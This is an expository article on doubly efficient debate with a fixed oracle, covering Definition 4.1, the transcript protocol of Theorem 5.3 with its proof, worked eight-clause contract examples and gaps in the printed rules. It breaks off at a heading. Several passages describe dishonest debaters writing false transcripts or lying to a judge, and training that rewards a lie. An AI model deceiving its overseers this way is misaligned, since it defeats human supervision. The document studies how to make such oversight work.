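# Doubly efficient debate with a deterministic oracle: the main theorems and their proofs

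## Checking a long computation that depends on human judgement

Doubly efficient debate is a method for checking the result of a long computation when some of the steps depend on human judgement. It comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. A judge with far less time than either debater decides which answer is right, and consults a person as rarely as possible. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) introduced the method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* as a way to train and supervise AI systems. "Doubly" means that both the judge and the debater defending the correct answer must be efficient.

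Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks like drafting a law or contract with a language model. Whether a clause is acceptable is a matter of judgement, and small slips can be expensive. They cite press reports of misplaced commas, one of which cost the US government $38.4 million. A drafter with bad intentions could do more damage. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. A few phrases in those laws gave him enormous personal power, and the legislators who voted for them did not notice.

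So someone has to read every clause. Training a model requires someone to mark its drafts as good or bad, and marking even one draft reliably requires an expert to read the whole document. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from the same difficulty and adds a second case, in which the checker wants to verify a model's output against a data set as large as the web while looking up very few entries. Both are cases of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that is too long or too complicated for people to check directly.

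### The oracle and the machine that consults it

Proving anything about such tasks requires a mathematical model of the person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an oracle, a standard device in complexity theory. An oracle O is a fixed function that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The question is a string of l bits and the answer is a single bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, written O: {0,1}^l → {0,1}. A procedure can put questions to the oracle and use the answers, but it has no access to the rule behind them, just as nobody has an explicit rule for how a lawyer judges whether a clause is acceptable. An oracle can also represent other outside sources of answers, such as search results or camera readings.

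"Fixed" is a strong assumption because it means that the same question always gets the same answer, whereas two real lawyers may disagree and one lawyer may change her mind. The paper treats this deterministic case as a warm-up before moving on to oracles whose answers are partly random. Theorems 5.1, 5.3 and 7.1 all concern the fixed oracle, and they contain the main ideas without any probabilities to keep track of.

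The task is expressed as an oracle machine, M, a step-by-step procedure that can query the oracle. Formally, M is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time before moving to a neighbouring cell, an internal state, and a finite table of rules that determines the next action. To query the oracle, M writes its question on the tape and receives the answer one step later.

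For a language model, M would more likely be a set of instructions in ordinary English. The paper's example is a plan for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. A model can do much of this on its own, but the oracle has to judge whether a study's flaws are "clear".

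M solves a yes-or-no problem: on input x, it outputs M(x), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Complexity theorists represent the problem by the set L of inputs whose correct answer is yes. They call such a set a language, and say that M decides L if M(x) = 1 exactly when x belongs to L. Restricting answers to one bit loses little generality, because standard techniques can recover a longer answer from a series of yes-or-no answers.

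The theorems measure a task by the following quantities, each of which may grow with n, the length of the input in bits:

- T is the number of steps M takes. A question to the oracle uses up at least one step, so M can ask at most T questions, and checking all of its answers directly could take as many as T human judgements.
- S is the memory M uses, in bits. It can be much smaller than T, because M can overwrite old notes as it goes.
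- l is the length of one oracle question in bits. If a clause runs to 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, a question that quotes it has an l of at least 8,000.

A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough line between feasible and infeasible work. At n = 100, n³ is one million, while the exponential 2^n is about 10^30.

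### A contract with eight clauses

Suppose a contract has eight clauses, and the question is whether all are acceptable. M keeps one bit of notes, r, which starts at 1. At step t, M queries the oracle on whether clause t is acceptable and sets r to (r AND answer), so r stays at 1 only while every answer is yes. After step 8, M outputs r. In this contract, only clause 6 is unacceptable.

| Step t | Oracle's answer on clause t | Transcript entry (r after the step) | Configuration after the step (clauses done, r) |
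| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | – | – | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | (4, 1) |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | (5, 1) |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | (6, 0) |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | (7, 0) |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | (8, 0) |

The last two columns record different things. The computation transcript is the list of bits M writes, one per step, ending in its output. Here it is 1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0, and the final 0 means that the contract is not acceptable. In the paper's notation, the transcript is a string y of T bits, where y_t is the bit M writes at step t and y_T = M(x). The entries are values of r, which need not match the oracle's answers. For example, clause 7 is acceptable, but entry 7 is 0 because r stays at 0 after one unacceptable clause.

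A configuration is a full snapshot of M at one moment, consisting of the contents of its memory, the position of its head, and its internal state. The paper's conference slides use the term "program state". The table represents each snapshot by a pair of numbers and leaves out the text of the contract, which does not change between steps.

Unlike a single transcript entry, a configuration contains everything needed to continue the computation. Someone given only the pair (5, 1), the contract and access to the oracle can resume at clause 6 and finish without knowing how the first five steps went. The fifth transcript entry is just the bit 1, which by itself doesn't even show how far M has got. A configuration does not record the earlier steps, but the full transcript covers all of them.

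The two records also differ in length. The transcript grows with the number of steps, so a contract with 10,000 clauses would have a transcript of 10,000 bits. The pair (clauses done, r) for that contract would fit into 15 bits, 14 for the counter and one for r. A full configuration is larger because M also needs memory for the text it is processing, but its size depends on S and hardly at all on T.

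The example simplifies by counting one step per clause, which makes T equal to 8. A real Turing machine would have to copy each clause onto its tape, one symbol at a time, before it could query the oracle about it. Its T would be well above 8, and its transcript would include the bits of every query as well as the values of r.

Checking M's answer directly takes eight human judgements, one for each clause. A reader who went through this contract in order could stop at clause 6, but to approve a contract with no bad clause she has to check every clause. Random sampling requires fewer judgements but is unreliable. If she picks two of the eight clauses at random, she has a one-in-four chance of including clause 6. With 10,000 clauses and a single bad one, a random sample of 100 includes it only 1% of the time.

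### Debate, and the result of 2023

Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI introduced the idea of supervising AI through debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They proposed a game in which two AI players answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One player's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In their example, the players are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can then consider how long a passport takes instead of comparing every destination in the world. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues regard whether this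 holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. They also proved that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE (the problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input length) before a polynomial-time judge.

In the 2018 framework, the debater with the correct answer might need an exponential number of steps to defend it. No real AI system has unlimited computing power, so that debater could lose simply by running out of time. Irving, by then at Google DeepMind, worked on the problem with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. They posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv on 23 November 2023, and it appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024. The conference version keeps the theorems and their numbering and explains the model at more length. In it, they also say that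 their results for the fixed oracle, including the proofs, are closely related to classical results in complexity theory. Research on how much human attention debate requires has continued since. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read.

The main result of the 2023 paper for a fixed oracle applies to any yes-or-no problem that an oracle machine M solves in T steps. Debater A argues that M(x) = 1 and debater B argues that M(x) = 0. There are rules for their debate under which the judge always reaches the correct answer, provided that the debater on the correct side plays the strategy the rules prescribe. This holds even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The strategy takes on the order of T log T steps, only a logarithmic factor more than running M. For a computation of a million steps,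 the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20.

The judge asks the oracle at most one question. The theorems state the limit as "a constant number" of questions, and in their protocols that constant is one. The eight-clause contract therefore needs one human judgement instead of the eight that direct checking takes, and a contract with 8,000 clauses would also need only one.

This count includes only the judge's questions. The debaters may consult the oracle as often as they like, and each consultation counts as one step in the model. In practice, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, a debater is an AI system that consults the oracle by predicting what a person would say. A person has to read a clause only when the judge asks a question. The saving in human time therefore depends on debaters that can predict human answers accurately, though the model does not require them to report those predictions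 truthfully.

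## What a doubly efficient debate protocol must guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove theorems about debate protocols. To define a protocol, they first say what a debate is, then what its rules must achieve.

A debate has three participants, all of them oracle machines that receive the same input x: the debaters A and B, and the judge V (for "verifier"). The debate lasts a set number of rounds. In each round, each debater computes a message from x and all messages from earlier rounds. After the last round, V applies the rules, queries the oracle if necessary, and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. A wins if the output is 1, and B wins if it is 0. The rules can make the debaters take turns by having one send an empty message while the other speaks.

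In this model, a debater is a strategy, which is a rule that determines the next message after any possible exchange so far. A fixed strategy can still react to the opponent, just as a chess program with fixed code responds differently to different moves.

### Definition 4.1

A (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol is a triple (A, B, V) of oracle machines. A and B each run in time P_time. V runs in time V_time and asks the oracle q questions. Let c and s be numbers with 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0. The protocol decides a language L with completeness c and soundness s if it meets two conditions:

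- Completeness: for every x in L and every oracle machine B′, however long B′ runs, V outputs 1 with probability at least c in the debate (A, B′, V).
- Soundness: for every x outside L and every oracle machine A′, however long A′ runs, V outputs 1 with probability at most s in the debate (A′, B, V).

A and B are the honest strategies that the protocol prescribes, and A′ and B′ are any strategies an opponent might use instead. If x is a contract and L is the set of acceptable contracts, completeness means that A can get an acceptable contract approved against any B′. Soundness means that B can get an unacceptable contract rejected against any A′. The guarantee for a given contract therefore depends on only one of the prescribed strategies, which is A if the contract is acceptable and B if it is not.

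The order of the quantifiers ("there is" and "for every") matters. The designer of the protocol must choose A, B and V before the input and the opponent are chosen, so one strategy A must beat every B′ on every input in L. If the order were reversed, each B′ would only have to lose to some A, which is a much weaker requirement. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move loses to some other move, but no single move beats all the others.

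A later protocol has only the reversed order in one of its two guarantees. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), A breaks a question into smaller claims and B estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The soundness guarantee is that for every strategy of A, there is a strategy of B that does well against it on average over a range of questions. The proof constructs B by playing A repeatedly against itself, so A must be fixed before B can be constructed.

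In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) return to the stronger order for the same class of problems. In their terms, this makes honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does. The 2025 protocol reaches only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other replies to it. They consider dominant strategies much easier to train for, but this is a practical judgement that their theorems don't cover. Definition 4.1 has the stronger order on both sides and applies to each input separately, not to an average.

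The time limit P_time applies only to the honest strategies. Without it, a winning strategy would exist almost automatically, because in a finite two-player game without chance, where the players take turns and see every move, one player always has a winning strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on this in their 2026 paper on how much of a debate the judge reads, where the debaters have unlimited computing power. The designer then only has to make sure that the winning strategy belongs to the side with the correct answer. When honest debaters have limited time, a protocol can also fail because the correct side's winning strategy takes too long to compute.

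### Why the fixed oracle gives certainty

If the oracle is fixed and the machines use no randomness, the same two debaters on the same input always produce the same messages and the same verdict, so V outputs 1 with probability either 0 or 1. Completeness requires this probability to be above 1/2, and therefore 1, while soundness requires it to be below 1/2, and therefore 0. This is why c = 1 and s = 0 in Theorems 5.1, 5.3 and 7.1, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that such a protocol "deterministically decides" L. The honest strategy also wins against an opponent who tosses coins, whatever the outcomes of the tosses.

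The looser values of c and s allow for oracles whose answers are partly random. The protocol for that case has c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, so the honest debater can lose a single debate by chance. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes this less likely. With c = 3/5, the majority of 101 debates is correct about 98% of the time.

### What "doubly efficient" adds

Definition 4.1 allows any values of P_time, V_time and q. A protocol is doubly efficient if these values are also small. The table shows how small they must be and compares this with the debate model that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

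| | Debate model of 2018 | Doubly efficient debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest debater's time (P_time) | No limit | Polynomial in n |
| Dishonest debater's time | No limit | No limit |
| Judge's time (V_time) | Polynomial in n | Linear in l, and linear or better in n |
| Judge's oracle questions (q) | Not counted separately | Fewer than linear, ideally a constant |

"Linear in l" means that the judge's time grows in proportion to the length of one oracle question. The judge has time to read a question, but usually not to follow the whole computation. "Polynomial in n" is a loose limit for the debaters, since a polynomial can still be large. The paper states a stricter aim, that arguing for the correct answer should take little more work than finding it.

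The number q counts only V's questions, because the debaters predict human answers instead of asking for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues insist that real people answer V's questions, to give assurance that people would agree with the model's decisions. The definition nevertheless gives all three machines the same oracle O, which amounts to assuming that the debaters always predict correctly.

### Three protocols that fall short

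Some bad protocols meet most of these requirements, and they show what each requirement is for.

Suppose first that V ignores the debaters and runs M itself. V always gets the right answer, so completeness and soundness hold with c = 1 and s = 0, and the protocol is valid under Definition 4.1. But the protocol isn't doubly efficient, because V takes at least as long as M and makes every oracle query that M makes, which saves no human time.

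A judge V who believes whoever speaks last needs very little computation, because V reads one claim and makes no oracle queries. If B speaks last, soundness holds, because B will say so if the contract is unacceptable, and V will reject it. Completeness fails, because B′ can say the same about an acceptable contract and V will reject that too. If A speaks last, completeness holds but soundness fails. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since V could satisfy completeness by approving everything or soundness by rejecting everything.

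The third protocol gets the right answer with little computation by the judge, but only if the honest debater can search through an enormous number of possibilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they limit the honest debater's time to avoid this problem. In a simplified version of an example from the prover-estimator paper, the question is whether a large number x is prime. A says that it is, and B wins only by naming a factor of x other than 1 and x, which V checks by division. If x is prime, B′ has no such factor to name, so completeness holds. If x is not prime, a factor exists and a B with unlimited time will find it, so soundness holds.

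This protocol is acceptable under the 2018 model, but no known strategy for B meets the limit on P_time that doubly efficient debate imposes. Suppose x is the product of two 1,024-bit primes. Trying every possible divisor up to the square root of x could take about 10^308 divisions, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring such numbers. A fast test can show that x is not prime without finding a factor, so B can know that A is lying and still lose if it doesn't find a factor in time.

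### What it means that truth is easier than lies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Definition 4.1 as formalising the idea that it should be "easier to tell the truth than to lie" or, in their conference slides, "harder to lie, than to refute a lie". The definition does not imply that lying takes a lot of computation. A dishonest debater can claim that an unacceptable contract is acceptable without doing any computation, and in the prime-number protocol A lies with a single word.

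The definition requires that an honest debater with limited time can beat a dishonest one with unlimited time. Lying may take no effort, but in the deterministic case no amount of computing power makes it succeed against the honest strategy. In 2018, Irving and colleagues left a similar claim to be tested by experiment. The 2023 paper proves this property for particular protocols, within a model where a person could judge every step of the computation.

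### Debate as a game to train on

Appendix C of the 2023 paper restates the guarantee in terms of game theory. For each input x, the judge's rules define a game G(V, x) between two players. The first player can choose any oracle machine as A, and the second can choose any oracle machine as B. The first player's expected payoff is the probability that V outputs 1, and the second player's is 1 minus that probability. The game is called zero-sum, even though the payoffs add up to 1, because subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes the total zero without changing what either player should do.

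If x is in L, the first player has a strategy that runs in time P_time and earns at least c against every opponent. If x is not in L, the second player has a strategy with the same time bound that earns at least 1 − s against every opponent. With a deterministic oracle, c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest debater earns the full payoff of 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as equivalent to Definition 4.1, but the two are equivalent only if the same A and the same B play every game. In the prime-number protocol, for any single x that is not prime, some machine has a factor of x written into its code and outputs it immediately. So B has a fast winning strategy for each such game, even though nobody knows one fast strategy that works for every x. Training needs the version with one strategy for all inputs, because a model has to answer questions it has not seen before.

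A and B start as language models that have already learned a good deal about human judgement from their training data. They then improve through self-play, in which they repeatedly play the debate game against each other and the training process rewards the winner. When V has a question for the oracle, a human rater answers it. Each debate therefore needs at most q human judgements, so the total grows with the number of debates but not with the length of the computation. With q = 1, a thousand debates about contracts of 10,000 clauses each take at most a thousand human judgements, whereas checking every clause would take ten million.

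After training, A and B still hold the debate, but no person answers questions, and the user trusts A's output unless B points out a flaw. (The 2018 proposal also allowed users to skip the debate at this stage and take the answer directly.) Definition 4.1 does not directly cover this use, because its guarantee concerns a verdict that V reaches with access to the oracle. Without a person to answer V's question, nobody checks whether B's objection is justified or whether B has stayed silent about a real flaw, so the user relies on what both models learned during training.

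The definition also leaves open whether training will find the honest strategy. It guarantees that a winning strategy exists and runs within the time limit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues make their conclusion about honest models conditional on training succeeding. Suppose the rules require A to write out its computation and B to point to one wrong step. Now suppose the contract is unacceptable, but A′ writes a false record and a poorly trained B points to a step that happens to be correct. The judge checks that step and rules for A′. Training has rewarded a lie, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because B did not play the prescribed strategy.

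In 2018, Irving and colleagues treated it as a separate hope that self-play would settle close to the best strategies and stay there. They described how models might instead learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to opponents who try it again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise lists "exploration guarantees" as required in addition to debate itself, meaning assurances that training tries enough of the possible strategies to find the good ones.

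Chen and colleagues object that debate depends on two models with equal abilities and proper incentives, one of which tells the truth. Definition 4.1 addresses part of this objection by requiring that the honest debater be able to win with far less computing power than its opponent. It does not ensure that the models have proper incentives or that either one is honest.

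## The transcript protocol: one debater writes every step, the other points to an error

In the simplest protocol of the 2023 paper, debater A writes out every step of the computation, debater B points to one step that A got wrong, and the judge V checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it to prove Theorem 5.3. Suppose an oracle machine M decides L in T steps, with oracle questions of length l. Then there is a debate protocol with cross-examination that deterministically decides L within these limits:

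- Each honest debater takes O(T log T) time.
- The judge takes O(l log T) time.
- The judge asks the oracle O(1) questions.

O(T log T) means at most a constant times T log T. (This O is unrelated to the oracle.) O(1) means at most a constant, which is one in this protocol. "Cross-examination" is a set of extra permissions. This protocol uses only one of them, which lets V read selected parts of what the debaters write.

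The amount of memory M uses, S, does not appear in any of the three limits, so V's work does not grow with S, unlike in the halving protocol of Theorem 5.1.

### The three moves

As before, A claims that M(x) = 1 and B disputes this. All three participants know the code of M.

1. A writes a string a of T bits, which should be the computation transcript y of M on x.
2. B names a step t at which A's entry a_t is supposedly wrong. B also names the relevant coordinates I(t), which are the earlier entries on which entry t depends.
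3. V reads a_t and the entries at those coordinates, then works out what M would write at step t given those entries. If the result equals a_t, V outputs 1 and A wins. If not, V outputs 0 and B wins.

The debate ends there, and A cannot reply to B's objection. The protocol is not recursive, because no move starts a smaller debate about part of the computation.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a step can be wrong either because A failed to follow M's instructions or because A predicted the oracle's answer incorrectly. V needs a person only to check a predicted answer.

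V checks only whether one step is right, not whether the contract as a whole is acceptable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore connect their protocols to process-based feedback, a way of training AI systems in which people assess the reasoning as well as the final result.

### Relevant coordinates

I(t) is the set of transcript positions that M reads when it computes y_t. For an ordinary Turing machine step, this set has constant size. For a step that receives an answer from the oracle, it can contain up to l positions, because the answer depends on all l bits of the question, which M wrote on its tape in earlier steps.

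In the eight-clause contract, entry t is (entry t − 1 AND the oracle's answer on clause t), so the only relevant coordinate of entry 7 is entry 6. Entry 1 has none, because r always starts at 1. V also needs the text of the clause, which it reads from the contract in the input.

When M is a set of instructions for a language model, the transcript is the text the model writes. Any word in that text could depend on everything before it, so V might have to read all of it. A can avoid this by stating in each step what the step relies on. In the paper's example of reviewing research on caffeine, A quotes the text from each study that explains why the study is included. If B objects to A's decision on one study, V can ask a person about that study's text and ignore the other studies.

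### The proof

Let f_t be the rule that determines entry t of the true transcript from its relevant coordinates, so that y_t = f_t(y_I(t)), where y_I(t) denotes the entries of y at the positions in I(t). The rule can also use bits of the input x, and at a query step it uses one oracle answer. Every position in I(t) is earlier than t because M can only read what it has already written.

For any string a that A might write, we say that entry a_t "follows" if a_t = f_t(a_I(t)), meaning that it is what M would have written if A's earlier entries were right. V checks this in the third move. V does not check whether a_t is true, meaning equal to y_t, because that could require running M from the start. We also assume that V outputs 0 whenever the last entry, a_T, is not 1. The printed list of moves lacks this rule, but the proof depends on it.

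The main step is to show that if every entry of a follows, then a is the true transcript. This takes an induction on t. Entry 1 depends on no earlier entries, so if it follows, it equals y_1. Now suppose that the first t − 1 entries of a are all true. The positions in I(t) are among them, so a_I(t) = y_I(t). Applying the same rule to the same bits gives the same result:

a_t = f_t(a_I(t)) = f_t(y_I(t)) = y_t

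So entry t is true as well. Repeating the argument up to step T gives a = y.

For soundness, suppose x is not in L, so y_T = 0. V rejects unless a_T = 1, so suppose A′ writes a_T = 1. Then a differs from y. B runs M on x to get y and compares it with a, entry by entry, to find the first entry t where they differ. All earlier entries of a match y, so f_t(a_I(t)) = f_t(y_I(t)) = y_t ≠ a_t. Entry t therefore does not follow, so B names it and V outputs 0.

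To prove completeness, suppose x is in L, so y_T = 1. A runs M and writes down y. The last entry is 1 and every entry follows, so V's check succeeds at whichever step B′ names, and V outputs 1.

This argument holds however much computing power the opponent has. The soundness argument covers all 2^T strings of T bits that A′ could choose. B′ can only choose which step to attack, and A's transcript withstands an attack on any step. The honest debaters have unequal tasks, since A must get every entry right, while B needs to find only one wrong entry.

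Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a shorter proof. They state that the transcript of A′ must contain a wrong step and that B can find one by running M. They leave out the induction and do not say which step B should name if A's transcript differs from B's in several places.

### Two lies about the contract

B should name the first difference because a later entry can be false and still follow from an earlier false entry. For example, the true transcript for the eight-clause contract is 1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0. The table compares two false transcripts for it, both beginning with five true entries.

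| Step t | Oracle's answer on clause t | True entry | A lies about clause 6 | Does the entry follow? | A changes only the result | Does the entry follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **no** | 0 | yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | **no** |

Suppose A lies about clause 6 and writes 1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1. B's own run first differs from this at step 6, so B names step 6 and gives entry 5 as the relevant coordinate. V reads a_5 = 1 and a_6 = 1, then asks the oracle whether clause 6 is acceptable. The oracle says no, so M would have written (1 AND 0) = 0. A wrote 1, so A loses, and V has used one human judgement.

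Entries 7 and 8 are also false, but B would lose by naming either one, because A computed them correctly from its lie about clause 6. At step 7, for example, V would read a_6 = 1, learn that clause 7 is acceptable, and compute (1 AND 1) = 1. That matches A's entry, so V would approve the contract. At entry 6, the first false one, V would catch the lie because all the earlier entries are true.

An entry can also match the true transcript without following from A's earlier entries. If A writes 1,1,1,1,1,1,0,1, entry 7 is 0, as in the true transcript. But A's entry 6 is 1 and clause 7 is acceptable, so M would have written 1 at step 7, and B could win by naming that step. B could also win by naming step 6, where A's transcript first differs from the true one. Naming the first difference works against every false transcript that ends in 1.

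Suppose A records the clauses correctly and changes only the result, writing 1,1,1,1,1,0,0,1, so the first error is at step 8. V reads a_7 = 0 and a_8 = 1. Since 0 AND anything is 0, entry 8 should be 0 whatever the oracle answers on clause 8, and V rejects the contract without querying the oracle. Here A failed to follow M's instructions, whereas the lie about clause 6 misstated the oracle's answer.

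B can also find the step to name without keeping a separate transcript. B checks A's entries in order, using A's earlier entries to check each one, and stops at the first that does not follow. All the entries before it are correct, so this is also the first step where A's transcript differs from the true one.

### Analysis: what the printed rules leave implicit

The printed rules have three gaps when checked against Definition 4.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not discuss these gaps, so the analysis below is not from the paper. All three are easy to fix, and the idea behind the theorem still holds.

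V has to check that the transcript ends in 1. Without this rule, A can win on the eight-clause contract by writing the true transcript, 1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0. Every entry is correct, so V's check succeeds at whichever step B names, and V outputs 1 even though the final 0 means the contract is unacceptable.

In their proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that if x is not in L, A′ must produce a transcript that does not match a correct execution of M. That is true only if the transcript has to end in 1. They may have treated this requirement as part of A's claim that M(x) = 1, but V still has to read one more bit, the last entry, to enforce it.

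The rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues posted in 2023 have the same gap as the conference version. Their protocol for partly random oracles avoids it because V outputs the last entry if B never objects. In their 2026 paper on how much of a debate the judge reads, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also close the gap for a version of the transcript protocol with the roles reversed. The debater who writes the transcript now argues that the answer is 0, and the challenger can point to the final output and wins if it is 1.

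In the printed rules, B tells V which entries are relevant, so a dishonest B may cause V to read the wrong ones. Suppose the question is whether an eight-clause contract contains a termination clause, and only clause 3 is one. M starts with r = 0 and at each clause sets r to (r OR answer), so r becomes 1 at clause 3 and stays there. An honest A therefore writes 0,0,1,1,1,1,1,1.

B′ names step 5 and gives entry 2 as the relevant coordinate, although the correct one is entry 4. V reads 0 at entry 2, learns that clause 5 is not a termination clause, and computes (0 OR 0) = 0. A wrote 1 at step 5, so V rules against A even though A made no mistake, and completeness fails.

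In this example V could easily notice the trick, because each step depends on the one before it. This is harder on a general Turing machine, where the symbol that M reads at step t is the one it wrote when its head last visited the same cell. The time of that visit can depend on the whole computation so far, which V does not have time to repeat.

The problem disappears if the dependencies are the same for every input of a given length. One way to do this is to replace M with a circuit, a fixed network of gates that each compute one bit from the bits on their input wires. An ordinary gate might compute the AND of two bits, while an oracle gate takes in a whole question and outputs the oracle's answer. Because the wiring doesn't depend on the input, everyone knows which gates feed into gate t. A writes down the value of every gate in order, and B only has to name a gate.

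Chen and colleagues model computations that depend on human judgement as circuits with oracle gates, and give the verifier a short description of the circuit. The 2026 version of the transcript protocol also uses a circuit that all parties know, but the circuit has no oracle gates and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Another way is to use a Turing machine whose head movements depend only on the input length and the step number. A standard construction converts any ordinary Turing machine into one of this kind and increases its running time by a logarithmic factor. An oracle machine would also have to make its oracle queries at steps fixed in advance. With either approach, V runs in O(l log T) time as long as it can look up each relevant position in O(log T) time.

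Alternatively, M can stay as it is, and A can list the relevant coordinates in each entry. If A points to an outdated entry for some cell, B can name a later step, still before t, at which M wrote to the same cell. V can check this objection if the entries also record the position of M's head.

To check a step, V also needs M's internal state, which the transcript as defined does not record. Suppose M changes its state when it passes the heading "Guarantees" and then applies a stricter test to every later clause. If B names the step for clause 7, V cannot determine from the values of r which test to apply.

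To fix this, A writes M's state next to each bit. M's number of states doesn't depend on the input length, so this adds a constant number of bits per step. The induction then works as before, with each entry now a bit and a state. A circuit doesn't need a separate fix, because A already writes down the value of every gate, including the gates that compute the state.

The rules also need a default for invalid moves. If A's transcript has fewer than T entries, or B names a step that does not exist, the debater who made the invalid move should lose.

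### Cross-examination

In Definition 5.2, a debate with cross-examination is an ordinary debate with two added permissions. A, B and V may question separate copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate with each other. V may also read chosen parts of the debate instead of all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit cross-examination to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who introduced it in 2020.

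Separate copies of a debater can make lying harder because their answers have to agree, which is also why police question suspects in separate rooms. If the debater is a language model, one can run several copies of it. Another option, which uses fewer resources, is to question a single model after deleting the earlier messages of the debate from its context.

The proof of Theorem 5.3 uses V's permission to read selectively, but not the permission to question copies of the debaters. V could not meet its time limit without selective reading, because reading all of A's transcript takes at least T steps. In the paper's protocol for partly random oracles, each debater does ask a copy of the other for a random number, and the sum of the two numbers decides a coin toss that neither debater can control.

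V can safely read only the entries needed to check the step B names, because A must finish the transcript before B names it. Suppose A could instead wait for B's objection and then supply only the entries V asks for. On the contract with the bad clause 6, A′ claims that the final entry is 1. If B names step 6, A′ says that entries 5 and 6 are 1 and 0, which is true. If B names step 8, A′ says that entries 7 and 8 are both 1, which passes V's check because clause 8 is acceptable. A′ passes the check in either case, although by the induction above, any single transcript ending in 1 would fail at some step.

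The 2026 paper uses "cross-examination" in a narrower sense. There it means the transcript protocol itself.

### Where the three limits come from

A has to run M once. The head moves at most one cell per step, so it stays within T cells of its starting position, and about log T bits are enough to record where it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow O(log T) time to simulate each step, which gives O(T log T) for the whole run. Writing down the transcript adds constant work per step.

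B also runs M once and compares up to T entries with A's. Naming step t takes about log T bits. Under the printed rules, B must also list up to l relevant positions, which adds about l log T bits. M writes each question one bit at a time, so l is at most T and the list adds at most about T log T bits.

V reads the number of the step, the list of up to l positions, and the entry at each position. The list is the longest part, at up to l log T bits. V then carries out one step of M, which may include sending the oracle one l-bit question. Checking the last entry of the transcript adds about log T, for a total of O(l log T). This bound does not depend on n, the length of the input, so V must be able to look up individual bits of a long contract without reading all of it.

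By definition, each step of M makes at most one oracle query. V checks only one step, so it makes at most one query.

Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses of 8,000 bits each. M needs 80 million steps just to copy the clauses into its questions, so let T be 80 million and l be 8,000. A step number then takes 27 bits. Leaving out constants, an honest debater's work is T log T, or about 2.2 billion, and V's is l log T, or about 216,000, which is roughly one ten-thousandth as much. The person who answers V's question reads one clause.

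### What the formal proof in Lean covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also produced a machine-checked proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. The proof covers Theorem 6.2, their result for partly random oracles, but not Theorem 5.3.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page on the Lean package index Reservoir, lists further limits. The formal proof focuses on whether the protocol reaches the right verdict. It leaves out memory and counts only oracle queries as time, so even for Theorem 6.2 it does not verify the time that the debaters and V spend on anything else.

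Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". The code he posted returns the last bit of the transcript if B never objects, so the formalised protocol includes an equivalent of the rule about the last entry, which the printed transcript protocol lacks.

Theorem 6.2 also applies to a fixed oracle, which is a partly random oracle whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, but it gives a much weaker result than Theorem 5.3. It guarantees only that the honest debater wins with probability 3/5, and the number of questions V asks grows with K², where K measures how strongly M's output can react to small changes in the oracle's probabilities. For the eight-clause contract, K is 8, because a small error in all eight answers can change the probability of approval by about eight times as much. With the constants printed in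 the paper, V would need more than a billion answers from the oracle to check one disputed clause, compared with one answer in the transcript protocol.

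## The halving protocol: narrowing the dispute to one step

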